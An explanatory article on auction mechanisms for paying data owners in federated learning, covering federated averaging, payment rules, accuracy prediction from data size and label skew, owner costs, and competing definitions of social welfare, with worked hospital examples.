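# Auctions for training data and compute in federated learning, and the social welfare they aim at

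## Why participants are paid, and how an auction runs

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold, without gathering the data in one place. Google researchers introduced it around 2016 for mobile phones. The photos people take and the messages they type are excellent training material, but much of this data is private and there is a lot of it, so few people would want a company to copy it all to a data centre. Other groups have since applied the idea to hospital records and to fraud detection across banks.

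An auction both recruits the participants and settles what each of them receives. The survey *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three roles. Data owners sell the use of their data and devices, buyers pay for the trained model, and an auctioneer collects the bids, picks the winners and sets the prices. Often the buyer is also the auctioneer. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) describes a market in which a separate broker runs the auction, and the design assumes that everybody can fully trust that broker.

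### One round of federated averaging

The original training procedure, federated averaging, is due to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends each one the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters). Each device makes several passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters a little after each small batch so that the model's errors shrink. The device then sends the adjusted parameters back, and the server averages them, giving each device a weight in proportion to the number of examples it holds:

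w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the model that device 1 returns, and n₁ is the number of examples on that device. If one device has 3,000 examples and returns 0.8 for some parameter, while another has 1,000 examples and returns 0.4, the new value is 0.7. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

Every round starts by sending all devices the same model, because averaging neural networks that started from different parameters can easily produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks, each on a different set of 600 images, and averaged them. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than the better of the two. Each device then makes several passes over its data to save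 communication, since a phone may upload at 1 megabyte a second or less and typically takes part only while it is charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Federated averaging needed between 10 and 100 times fewer rounds than having devices report back after every step.

The weights in the formula depend on how many examples each owner has, not on how useful they are. The data on a phone reflects its owner's habits, so an owner with a great many lopsided examples skews the average heavily. A buyer therefore has reason to care about who takes part as well as how many do.

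Local training is no longer universal. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that variants of federated averaging remain among the most popular algorithms, but it also proposes a new definition of the field. The old definition required raw data to stay on the device, while the new one requires that owners keep control over which computations may use their data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system for its Android keyboard, which takes advantage of the change. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to servers, where training runs inside hardware that hides the data from the server's operator. Users can still opt out. Most auction designs assume the older arrangement, in which an owner supplies computing power along with data. Under the newer one, the owner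 uses less energy, so payment mostly compensates for the data and the privacy risk.

### Why an owner might refuse

Early work on federated learning assumed that participants would be willing. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who designed the *FMore* auction for devices at the edge of a network, argue that a rational owner will not give away the battery, bandwidth and computing power that training uses. Some owners must also prepare their data before training starts. Sensor data, for example, may need people to label it, remove duplicates and check for anomalies.

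Participants also risk their privacy. Their raw data stays at home, but the update they return depends on it and can reveal some of it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a language model that represents text by which words occur in it, where the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Defenses such as secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many updates, reduce this risk, but some owners still care about it, and some care more than others. *JSAM* (2026) is a payment scheme that compensates owners specifically for this privacy cost.

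These costs are probably very small for a small keyboard model on a phone that is plugged in overnight. McMahan and colleagues describe computation as essentially free compared with communication for many types of model. But Daly and colleagues found in 2024 that the memory and processors of phones had become the main bottleneck for training large models. So the case for paying owners for computation is weak for the applications that made federated learning famous, but much stronger for larger models.

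The finished model alone is also a poor reward for joining. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) point out in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* that its benefits arrive late, are uncertain, and go to everybody who took part. A hospital with excellent records bears the full burden of contributing them but shares the gain with hospitals whose records are poor. Rewarding everyone with the model also invites free-riding, in which a participant sends back the model it received, perhaps with a little noise added to disguise it, and collects the improved version without training anything.

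Participants can be paid in business reputation or a share in the trained model as well as in cash, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). The survey distinguishes networks of devices, which have between a hundred and ten billion participants, from consortia of fewer than a hundred companies or institutions. Most research on incentives concerns the device networks. The survey also notes that a few good participants can outperform a large number of slow ones with bad data, so a payment scheme that only attracts more participants may make the model worse.

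### Bids instead of a posted price

Suppose three owners would each need at least 2, 5 and 9 euros to take part, and the buyer wants two of them. A price of 5 euros would attract exactly two. But the buyer does not know these minimums. If it offers 4 euros, only one owner joins, and if it offers 9, all three join and it overpays two of them.

With a posted price, the buyer announces one rate and each owner decides how much, if anything, to supply. With a contract menu, the buyer offers several packages of work and reward, designed so that each type of owner does best by choosing the package meant for it. Owners can only take a package or leave it. In an auction, the owners report their costs and what they can supply, and the buyer chooses after seeing these reports. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2019) give this as their reason for preferring an auction in *Toward an Automated Auction Framework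 for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market*.

I should not make it sound as though posted prices are hopeless, and the theory of markets in general shows that they are not.

*Asymptotically Efficient Multi-Unit Auctions via Posted Prices* (2018) builds on work by Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, who proved that well-chosen posted prices can secure at least half of the best achievable expected welfare, even when the seller does not know exactly what each customer would pay. Their result concerns the sale of goods, so it applies to buying data only by analogy. *Posted Price versus Hybrid Mechanisms in Freight Transportation Marketplaces* (2021) is a closer match because it studies a platform that pays carriers to move loads. There, an auction that uses the best posted price as a ceiling never pays a carrier more than that price, and on average it pays less. The saving may not be large in every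 market, and an auction requires time and messages from participants that a posted price does not.

### From announcement to payment

*An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a reverse auction, in which sellers compete to supply a buyer. The buyer is a mobile network's base station, which also acts as auctioneer, and the sellers are phone users.

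The base station announces the training task and the auction's rules. Each phone then calculates how much energy it would need to take part, choosing the processor speed and transmission power that use the least energy while meeting the deadline. It submits one or more bids, and in each it states the radio channels and antennas it would need, how precisely it will solve its local training problem, and the cost it claims. The base station then selects the winners, sets their payments and allocates the channels. The winners train, return their updates, and receive their money when training ends.

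The buyer's valuation is the amount of money that the model produced by a given set of owners is worth to it. An owner's cost is what taking part uses up or puts at risk. An owner's utility is its payment minus its cost, and the buyer's utility is its valuation minus the payments and its own expenses. Social welfare is the sum of all these utilities. Le and colleagues try to maximise it when they choose winners.

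Some designs, such as *FMore*, hold a new auction in every round. *FMore* replaces federated averaging's random selection of devices with a ranking of sealed bids, which only the bidder and the buyer can see. The buyer ranks bids by the value of the resources offered minus the price. In the paper's worked example, five devices compete for three places. One of them offers 3,500 training examples and 75 megabits of bandwidth at a price of 0.18 (on a normalised scale) and comes fourth. In the next round it offers 4,000 examples and 80 megabits at 0.15 and comes first, while a rival offering the same resources at 0.20 loses its place. The design assumes that winners deliver what they bid, and it blacklists those who do not.

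### Kinds of auction and payment rules

| Auction | Who competes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Several owners, for one buyer | Ten hospitals quote prices to a company that wants a scan-reading model. |
| Forward | Several buyers, for one owner | Three companies bid for one hospital's participation. |
| Double | Buyers and owners at once | A company bids 60, a hospital asks 40, and they trade at 50. |
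| Combinatorial | Bidders for bundles | A company bids for X-rays and blood tests together, because it needs both. |

The reverse auction is the most common type in federated learning, according to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya. The price of 50 in the double auction is the midpoint between the bid and the ask, which *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives as the typical rule. The types can overlap, as in Le and colleagues' auction, which is reverse because phones sell to one buyer and combinatorial because each bid covers a bundle of channels and antennas.

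The auctioneer must also decide how to set payments from the bids. Suppose three hospitals bid 40, 55 and 70, and the buyer needs one. Under a first-price rule, the lowest bidder wins and receives 40. Under a second-price rule, it still wins but receives 55, the second-lowest bid.

The payment rule affects what hospitals bid. If the winner's true cost is 40, it makes no profit under the first-price rule by bidding 40, so it will pad its bid and hope to stay below its rivals. Under the second-price rule, its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. Bidding above 40 can only lose it a profitable job, and bidding below 40 can only win it a job at a loss. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea to auctions with several winners.

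### What designers want from an auction

In a truthful auction, no bidder can gain by misreporting, but papers differ in which reports they mean. Le and colleagues mean the cost a phone claims. *FMore* means the quality of the resources that owners declare. It uses first-price payment, which gives owners a reason to ask for more than their costs.

Individual rationality means that no truthful participant ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. Budget balance means that the payments do not exceed what the buyer gets or has set aside. The example above shows that these properties can conflict. A buyer with a budget of 50 can afford the cheapest hospital under the first-price rule, but not at the second price of 55.

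Designers also want the auction to finish in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bidders. Checking every possible set of winners does not meet this requirement, since 30 bidders already form more than a billion sets. Jiao and colleagues and Le and colleagues each show that their problem of choosing the welfare-maximising winners is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Both use greedy algorithms, which add winners one at a time and may not find the best set.

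Tang and colleagues list three further properties: resistance to collusion, fairness, and Pareto efficiency, which in this literature usually means that the auction maximises social welfare. Few auctions are designed to have all seven. *FMore*, for example, does not consider collusion or bidders who enter under several false names.

The same survey sorts the research first by the party a method serves, then by the type of auction, and then by the goal. Jiao and colleagues' work falls under methods that help a buyer in a reverse auction to maximise social welfare. The categories overlap, and *FMore* appears both as a tool for buyers and as a tool for owners, but they make two gaps easy to see. The reverse-auction studies assume a single buyer, and the survey lists only four studies that help owners decide what to offer and at what price, each of which handles only one concern, such as energy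 use.

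## Valuing data and costing compute

To compare bids, an auctioneer needs to know what the trained model would be worth with each possible set of data owners, and what taking part would cost each owner. Owners can work out their own costs. The model's value is harder to estimate because the buyer has never seen the data, and training a trial model for every possible set would cost far more than the auction could save. So the buyer predicts the model's accuracy from a few facts about each owner, then assigns a monetary value to that accuracy.

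### Predicting accuracy from size and skew

Jiao and colleagues predict accuracy from how much data the owners have and how skewed its labels are. Label skew is the gap between the mix of classes in one owner's data and the mix in the whole population. They measure it with the earth mover's distance, which here is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between a class's share of the owner's data and its share of the population.

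Suppose the data are handwritten digits, and each of the ten digits makes up 10% of the population. An owner with only 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s, in equal numbers, has 25% of each. The share of each of those four digits is 0.15 too high and the share of each of the six missing digits is 0.10 too low, so the skew is 4 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.10 = 1.2. An owner whose mix matches the population has a skew of 0, and an owner with a single digit has a skew of 1.8.

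For a set of owners, let D be their total amount of data and Δ the average of their skews. The predicted accuracy q is

q = α − κ₁ · e^(−κ₂ · (κ₃D)^α)

where α = κ₄ · e^(−((Δ + κ₅) / κ₆)²)

Jiao and colleagues chose the constants to match experimental results: κ₁ = 0.361, κ₂ = 4.348, κ₃ = 0.001, κ₄ = 0.993, κ₅ = 0.31 and κ₆ = 1.743.

The quantity α is the accuracy that the model approaches as the amount of data grows. The formula subtracts from it the shortfall from having too little data. This shortfall is κ₁ when there is no data, and κ₂ and κ₃ set how quickly it shrinks. In the formula for α, κ₄ is an upper limit, κ₆ sets how fast α falls as skew increases, and κ₅ shifts the curve so that α is already falling at zero skew. Since α is also an exponent, a model trained on skewed data approaches its lower accuracy limit sooner.

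With no skew, the accuracy ceiling is 0.993 × e^(−(0.31/1.743)²), or about 0.96. At a skew of 1.2, it is 0.993 × e^(−(1.51/1.743)²), or about 0.47. Under this formula, a model trained on data with that skew gets fewer than half the digits right, however much data it uses.

| Total data D (normalised units) | Skew 0 | Skew 0.6 | Skew 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
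| 400 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ceiling | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Each additional unit of data improves accuracy less than the one before, because the shortfall in accuracy shrinks exponentially as data grows. At zero skew, going from 100 to 200 units adds about 8 percentage points of accuracy, but going from 400 to 500 adds only 2.

Jiao and colleagues convert accuracy into money by multiplying it by 100, so each percentage point is worth one unit of money to the buyer. This is convenient but doubtful. For a model that reads medical scans, going from 60% to 61% is probably worth nothing, while going from 95% to 96% may be worth a great deal.

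### Two workers and one easy dataset

Jiao and colleagues based the curve on a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and two workers who trained together for ten rounds. They varied how much data and how many different digits each worker had, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. The curve fits these results well up to a skew of 1.2, the highest they allow.

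The formula fits less well at the extremes. With no data and no skew, it gives an accuracy of 0.60, although an untrained model would get about one digit in ten right. The experiment also does not show whether the curve holds for more than two owners, longer training, or tasks harder than recognizing digits.

An older experiment on the same digits gives reason to doubt it. The skew measure comes from *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018), a study of why federated averaging loses accuracy on skewed data. Each owner pulls its copy of the model towards its own classes, so the copies drift apart between averaging steps. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how far the averaged model can end up from one trained on all the data in one place. This limit grows with the earth mover's distance, the learning rate and the number of training steps between averages. They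 then measured accuracy at several levels of skew.

| Skew | Ceiling from the formula of Jiao and colleagues | MNIST accuracy measured by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98.6% |
| 0.36 | 86% | 98.6% |
| 0.72 | 70% | 98.5% |
| 1.08 | 53% | 98.4% |

Zhao and colleagues used ten owners and 500 rounds, and although each owner's data was skewed, all ten digits were equally common in the combined data. Two workers with four digits each have at most eight digits between them, and only four if their digits coincide. A model trained without any 7s will not recognise one. Much of the fall from 0.96 to 0.47 therefore probably comes from missing digits and short training rather than from skew itself. In an auction with fifty owners, hardly any digits would be missing, so the formula would badly undervalue skewed owners.

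### Why the average skew misleads

Suppose one owner has only odd digits and another has only even ones. Each has a skew of 1.0, but together they have a perfect mix. Two owners with only odd digits also have a skew of 1.0 each, but together they still lack half the digits. The formula gives both pairs the same ceiling, 0.56.

The remedy is to choose owners by their combined mix of classes. Lutz, Steidl and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Federated Learning with FedEntOpt*, pick owners one at a time, always adding the one that brings the group's combined classes closest to equal shares. Their method beat rival methods by up to 6% in accuracy under standard conditions, and by more than 30% when few owners took part or many dropped out. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*, start with ten random owners and add up to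 five more that improve the combined mix. On severely skewed digit data, this raised the score of federated averaging from 0.50 to 0.78 (1 is perfect). Some of that gain may come from having fifteen owners in a round instead of ten.

The average also gives every owner the same weight. If one owner has nine units of perfectly mixed data and another has one unit with a skew of 1.2, the average skew is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.76. If each skew were weighted by the amount of data its owner holds, as models are in federated averaging, the average would be 0.12 and the ceiling 0.93. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) reports the same weakness in another measure of skew, the average entropy of the owners' data, which also ignores how much data each owner holds.

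### Newer tests of size and skew

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that skew lowers accuracy, but the pattern of loss differs between studies. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, split four datasets among 30 simulated owners and measured skew with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical class mixes to 1 for mixes with no class in common. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was 66% at a distance of 0, 63% at 0.5, 59% at 0.75 and 43% at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues had also found that accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply, whereas the curve of Jiao and colleagues drops 8 points by a skew of 0.3.

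The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. Jimenez and colleagues found that, from the lowest skew to the highest, accuracy fell by 10 points on pictures of clothing, 17 on heart recordings, 23 on CIFAR-10 and 36 on forest-cover records. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), moderate skew lowered accuracy by about 4.5% on average, while extreme skew cut it to less than half. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, found that skew barely harmed accuracy on MNIST unless each owner held a single digit, but clearly harmed it on CIFAR-10. A buyer that fits its curve on digits and uses it to buy photographs or patient records could misjudge accuracy by tens of points.

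On one of the small datasets in *Fed-IGTD*, accuracy rose when skew went from none to moderate, then dropped sharply. Results can also vary at the same level of skew. On another small dataset, scores under severe skew ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the random seed.

The total amount of data is a more reliable measure, though not in every setting. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that some incentive models make an owner's benefit depend only on this total, which makes sense only if all owners' data is interchangeable. Tsai and colleagues argue that when owners have the same mix of data, the way examples are divided among them does not matter, provided the server weights each update by its number of examples. Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that uneven amounts did little harm. Privacy protection can change this. *Statistical Limits and Efficient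 Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) split a fixed total of 20,000 examples among more and more owners, with random noise added to hide individual records. The error of federated averaging rose sharply, while that of three other training methods stayed fairly stable.

The formula does not account for label errors, which can be worse than skew. Tsai and colleagues relabelled digits so that, for instance, all 1s became 2s and all 2s became 3s. When they shifted enough classes this way, learning failed completely.

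*Pre-Deployment Complexity Estimation for Federated Perception Systems* (2026) proposes a score that a buyer can compute before any training. The score combines the complexity of the data with that of the federated set-up, and it accounted for 81% of the variation in the best accuracy reached on MNIST and closely related datasets. This is encouraging for buyers, but it shows only that prediction can work within one family of easy tasks.

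### Can an extra owner make the model worse?

Under the formula of Jiao and colleagues, the buyer should sometimes turn away an owner who asks for no payment. Suppose nine owners each have 20 units of perfectly mixed data, which gives a predicted accuracy of 0.805. Adding a tenth owner, who also has 20 units but only four of the ten digits, raises the average skew to 0.12 and lowers the predicted accuracy to 0.797.

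Tsai and colleagues ran almost this experiment. Nine in ten owners had a perfect mix of classes, and the rest had only two, four or seven classes. Excluding the skewed owners made the model less accurate on both digits and photographs, although including them meant more rounds of training. In contrast, excluding owners with mislabelled data helped a great deal when they made up 80% of all owners.

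*A Truthful Reverse Auction Mechanism for Federated Learning Utility Maximization Resource Allocation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses no fitted curve. It requires only that the value function be monotone, meaning that an extra owner never lowers the value, and submodular, meaning that an owner adds less the larger the group it joins. This leaves fewer assumptions to get wrong, but mislabelled data violates monotonicity, and very different data may too. In *PQFed* (2025), accuracy for one owner rose as increasingly dissimilar owners joined, then fell. That owner cared only about its own kind of data, however, and a buyer who wants a model for everybody may gain from owners that would lower this one's accuracy.

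### What the buyer has to know

Computing a skew requires a reference mix, which Jiao and colleagues assume is public knowledge or something the buyer can estimate from its own past data. The right reference is obvious for digits but less so for a disease that affects 5% of people. An owner with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients has a skew of 0.9 against the population, although the model may need such balanced records. Düsing and Cimiano tried both equal shares and the owners' true combined mix as the reference. Equal shares worked best when individual owners were skewed, and the combined mix worked best when it was itself lopsided. They obtain the combined mix through secure aggregation, so the server learns only the total for each class.

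The rest of the information has to come from the data owners. In the auction of Jiao and colleagues, each owner submits its bid along with how much data it has and how skewed that data is, and the design assumes that no owner overstates the amount or understates the skew. Lutz and colleagues have owners send their full class counts once before training, which gives the server more information than a single skew figure would. Tsai and colleagues distrust all such reports, because owners may not know how their data compares with everybody else's, may not want to reveal it, and may lie to get selected.

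Some methods do not rely on the owners' reports. Tsai and colleagues score each returned model on the server's own images, so the score is available only after the owner has trained. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) infers each owner's class mix without using its label counts. The inferred mixes were closer to the truth than a weak baseline that assumes equal shares of every class.

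### What taking part costs an owner

Jiao and colleagues add up three costs. Data costs are the number of examples times a price per example, which covers collecting, labelling and cleaning them. Computation costs are

examples × passes per round × rounds × model size × unit cost

They assume, based on earlier measurements of energy use, that this cost is proportional to the number of examples. Doubling the model's size or the number of rounds doubles the computing cost but does not change the data cost.

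Transmission costs are the power a device needs to send its update, times the time it spends sending, times the price of energy. The time is the model size divided by the transmission rate R, once for every round. The power follows from Shannon's formula for how much information a radio channel can carry:

power = (2^(R/W) − 1) × W / h

Here W is the bandwidth the device gets and h is the quality of its connection. If R and h are both 1, the device needs a power of 1 at a bandwidth of 1, 1.5 at a bandwidth of 0.5, and 3.75 at a bandwidth of 0.25. If h is ten times smaller and R and W stay the same, the device needs ten times the power.

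The cost of uploading an update does not depend on the number of training examples. It is the same for a phone with 100 examples as for one with 10,000, so owners with little data cost more per example. The buyer also pays to average the updates and send out the new model, and both costs grow with the number of owners.

In the simulations of Jiao and colleagues, the buyer's averaging cost matters more than the owners' computation and data costs. An owner has at most ten units of data, for which computation costs at most 0.025 and the data itself at most 0.001. If the buyer already has 100 units of unskewed data, ten more are worth about 1.0 to it, so these two costs hardly affect who should win. But each extra owner adds 0.25 to the buyer's averaging cost, which is more than the roughly 0.16 that ten more units are worth once the buyer has 500. These numbers are simulation settings, not measurements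 from a real market.

The formula omits the cost of lost privacy. It also omits fixed costs, such as a lawyer's review of the contract, which for a hospital probably exceed the cost of electricity. These omissions matter little for the auction, because the buyer sees only the bid, and the bid can include all the owner's costs of taking part.

### A market with three owners

Suppose a company wants a model that reads medical scans, and three hospitals, A, B and C, could train it. A and B are large city hospitals with similar patients. C is smaller but sees cases that A and B rarely see. The company has no costs of its own and has predicted, in thousands of euros, what the model would be worth to it with each set of hospitals. Taking part costs A 20, B 15 and C 10.

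| Hospitals | Value of the model | Total cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A and B | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| A and C | 90 | 30 | **60** |
| B and C | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The best choice is A and C, with a welfare of 60. All three hospitals together make the best model, but adding B to A and C raises the model's value by only 10 and costs 15. Ranking the hospitals individually would also lead to the wrong choice. A and B have the largest margins on their own, but they make the worst pair because their data overlaps.

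The value of B's data therefore depends on who else has joined. It adds 50 if B is alone, 35 after C, 20 after A and 10 after both. One way to get a single figure is the Shapley value, which averages a hospital's added value over all the orders in which the hospitals could join. Each hospital's data adds less as others join but never reduces the total, so these values are monotone and submodular, as Liu and colleagues require.

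A small error in the prediction can change the choice. If the company overestimated the value of the full set at 106 instead of 100, it would hire all three hospitals and end up with 55 instead of 60.

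## What social welfare measures

After estimating the model's value and collecting the owners' bids, an auctioneer still needs an objective for ranking the possible sets of owners. Many of the auctions described so far maximise social welfare, but papers also use that term, or a similar one, for quantities that rank the same sets differently.

### Why payments cancel

Suppose a buyer hires a set S of data owners. The buyer gains v(S), the value of the model they produce, bears its own costs k(S), and pays each owner i an amount pᵢ. Each owner i bears a cost cᵢ for taking part.

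buyer's utility = v(S) − k(S) − sum of the payments pᵢ

owner i's utility = pᵢ − cᵢ

When these are added up, every payment appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, which leaves

W(S) = v(S) − k(S) − sum of the costs cᵢ

Jiao and colleagues maximise this sum, though they consider only sets whose members ask for different radio channels.

In the market with three hospitals, the company's best choice is A and C, whose model is worth 90 and whose costs are 20 and 10. Social welfare is therefore 60, and the payments can vary widely without changing it.

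| Paid to A | Paid to C | Company's utility | A's utility | C's utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 35 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | −10 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

In the last row the company loses money, but welfare is still 60. Maximising welfare therefore determines who should take part but not how the participants share the gain, so designers have to impose individual rationality and budget balance as separate requirements.

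Payments cancel out of the sum only if a euro counts the same whoever holds it and moving it costs nothing. If a broker keeps a fee, the broker's utility belongs in the sum too. Payments also affect welfare indirectly, because they influence what owners bid, and the auctioneer has to use bids in place of true costs. If A bid 35 instead of its true cost of 20, hiring A and C would appear to be worth 45. The auctioneer would choose B and C, worth 50, and welfare would be 10 lower than with A and C.

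### Least cost for a required quality

Some auctions fix the quality that the model must reach and choose the owners who can deliver it at the lowest social cost, which is the sum of those owners' costs. Zhou and co-authors use this objective in the auction described under "Auctions over many rounds with a fixed budget".

If the company requires a model worth at least 75, four sets of hospitals qualify. A and B cost 35, A and C cost 30, B and C cost 25, and all three cost 45. The auction selects B and C, with a welfare of 50. A and C would have cost 5 more and produced a model worth 15 more, but this auction does not count value above the requirement.

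| Required value | Cheapest set | Cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | C | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | A | 20 | 40 |
| 75 | B and C | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | A and C | 30 | **60** |
| 100 | A, B and C | 45 | 55 |

The cheapest set is also the best only if the requirement is above 75 and no higher than 90. Minimizing cost is the right objective when extra quality has no value, for example when a model only has to pass a fixed accuracy test. It also means the buyer doesn't have to put a price on each percentage point of accuracy, which is the most doubtful step in Jiao and colleagues' valuation.

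A buyer can also combine the two objectives. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maximises welfare subject to a limit on the model's error, which can be strict for healthcare and looser for recommendation systems. With a required value of 75, the combined objective selects A and C.

### Counting only the sellers

In *Privacy as Commodity*, owners sell a measured loss of privacy. Each owner adds random noise to its update, in an amount set by a number called ε (epsilon). Epsilon comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output can depend on any one input. Apart from a small allowance for failure, changing one input can change the probability of any output by at most about 10% at an ε of 0.1, and by at most a factor of almost 150 at an ε of 5. An owner's cost is v·ε, where v is the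 value it places on each unit of ε. For example, an owner with a v of 0.4 who sells an ε of 2 bears a cost of 0.8.

The paper's auction, MFG-RegretNet, is a neural network with about 50,000 parameters. The broker feeds it all the bids and their average, and it outputs how much ε to buy from each owner and what to pay. If the payments exceed the budget, the broker scales them down. The use of the average comes from mean-field game theory (the "MFG" in the name), which replaces many competitors with one typical opponent. During training, the designers search for the false bid that would gain each owner the most and penalise the network for that gain, the owner's "regret". This makes the auction approximately truthful. The paper proves exact truthfulness only for PAC, a simpler auction that hires the owners with the lowest v.

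The paper's "participant social welfare" is the sum of pᵢ − vᵢεᵢ over the owners. It omits the server's gain from the model, as the designers acknowledge, and they judge the model separately by its accuracy. Because the buyer is left out, payments no longer cancel. For the three pairs of payments to A and C above, this measure would be 0, 25 and 70, and the company loses money in the case that gives 70.

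The experiments, with 100 owners and a budget of 50 per round, show the same effect. In the table below, VCG is a version that hires a fixed number of the cheapest owners, and CSRA and RegretNet are earlier auctions. The privacy cost is the payments minus the owners' surplus.

| Auction | Paid to owners | Owners' surplus | Privacy cost | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 37.2 | 12.8 | 92.4% |
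| RegretNet | 49.2 | 36.5 | 12.8 | 92.8% |
| CSRA | 31.8 | 29.5 | 2.3 | 90.1% |
| VCG | 8.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 92.6% |

MFG-RegretNet's surplus is nine times that of VCG, but it also pays out six times as much. The extra payment does not improve the model, since training without any noise also reached 92.6%. On these figures, VCG obtained an equally good model at about a third of the privacy cost, so welfare in the full sense was probably higher under VCG. This cost estimate is rough, because the published results also list VCG as using its whole budget, which is inconsistent with payments of 8.2 out of 50.

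The network's training also favors sellers, because it aims for high "revenue", which in a reverse auction is the amount the buyer pays. Sellers' surplus is a sensible target for a cooperative that bargains on behalf of data owners, but it doesn't show whether an auction picked the right owners.

### The buyer's profit

A company that runs its own auction will usually care most about its own utility. If it knew every hospital's cost, it would still hire the same hospitals, A and C, pay them exactly 20 and 10, and keep the whole 60.

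Maximising profit and maximising welfare can require different offers when the buyer does not know the owners' costs. Suppose only one hospital is available, its data would produce a model worth 60, and its cost is equally likely to be 20 or 50. If the company offers 50, the hospital always accepts, so the company earns 10 and welfare averages 25. If the company offers 20, the hospital accepts only when its cost is 20. Average profit doubles to 20, but average welfare falls to 20, because the company misses a trade that would have added 10 to welfare whenever the cost is 50. For the same reason, auctions that maximise profit often set a ceiling on bids, which turns away some owners whose data is worth more than it costs.

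### When the owners use the model too

Banks or hospitals often train a model for their own use, with no outside buyer. Welfare is then the value of the model to every organisation that uses it, minus the costs of those that train it.

Tang and Wong (2021), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, treat the work of training a model shared by several organisations as a public good. The organisations cannot withhold the model from a member that did no training, and one member's use of it takes nothing from the others. They argue that ordinary auctions do not fit this case because the central server's operator only coordinates the training and does not own the model, so it has no reason to pay anyone.

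Suppose the three hospitals drop the company, use the model themselves, and each get a third of its value. C is already training. If A joined, the model's value would rise from 40 to 90, but A would receive only 16.7 of the extra 50 and bear a cost of 20, so it stays out. B also stays out, because it would gain 11.7 at a cost of 15. C trains alone, and welfare is 30 instead of 60. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier, more extreme result, that almost nobody contributes data when everybody gets the model unconditionally.

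Side payments can solve the problem. B and C would each be 16.7 better off if A joined, and A needs only 3.3 to break even. The right payments are hard to find when no participant knows what the model is worth to the others.

In Tang and Wong's mechanism, each organisation tells the server how many rounds of training it wants and names a price per round. The server sets the number of rounds to the average request and arranges the organisations in a ring. For every round, each organisation receives the price named by the next organisation minus the price named by the one after that. If hospitals A, B and C name prices of 1, 3 and 2, then A receives 3 − 2 = 1 per round, B receives 2 − 1 = 1, and C receives 1 − 3 = −2, meaning it pays 2. Each price is added once and subtracted once, so the transfers always sum to zero.

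No organisation can change its own rate. Each one therefore takes the rate as given and wants more rounds until the next round would cost it more than it brings in. In equilibrium they all want the same number, and for each of them

value of one more round − cost of one more round + rate = 0

Summing this over all organisations cancels the rates, so the last round's total value equals its total cost, which is the condition for maximum welfare. In a simulation with ten organisations that valued accuracy equally, no organisation paid another. When five of them valued it four times as highly as the rest, those five paid the others. The proof assumes that each organisation acts alone, but naming a price is free, so an organisation could raise its price as a favour to a neighbour in the ring, perhaps in return for money.

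Li and colleagues consider a platform that holds the model and can withhold it. Each client can join the training, buy the finished model or do without it, and the buyers' payments help reward those who train. Once a model exists, giving it to another client takes no extra resources, so welfare is highest when every client has it.

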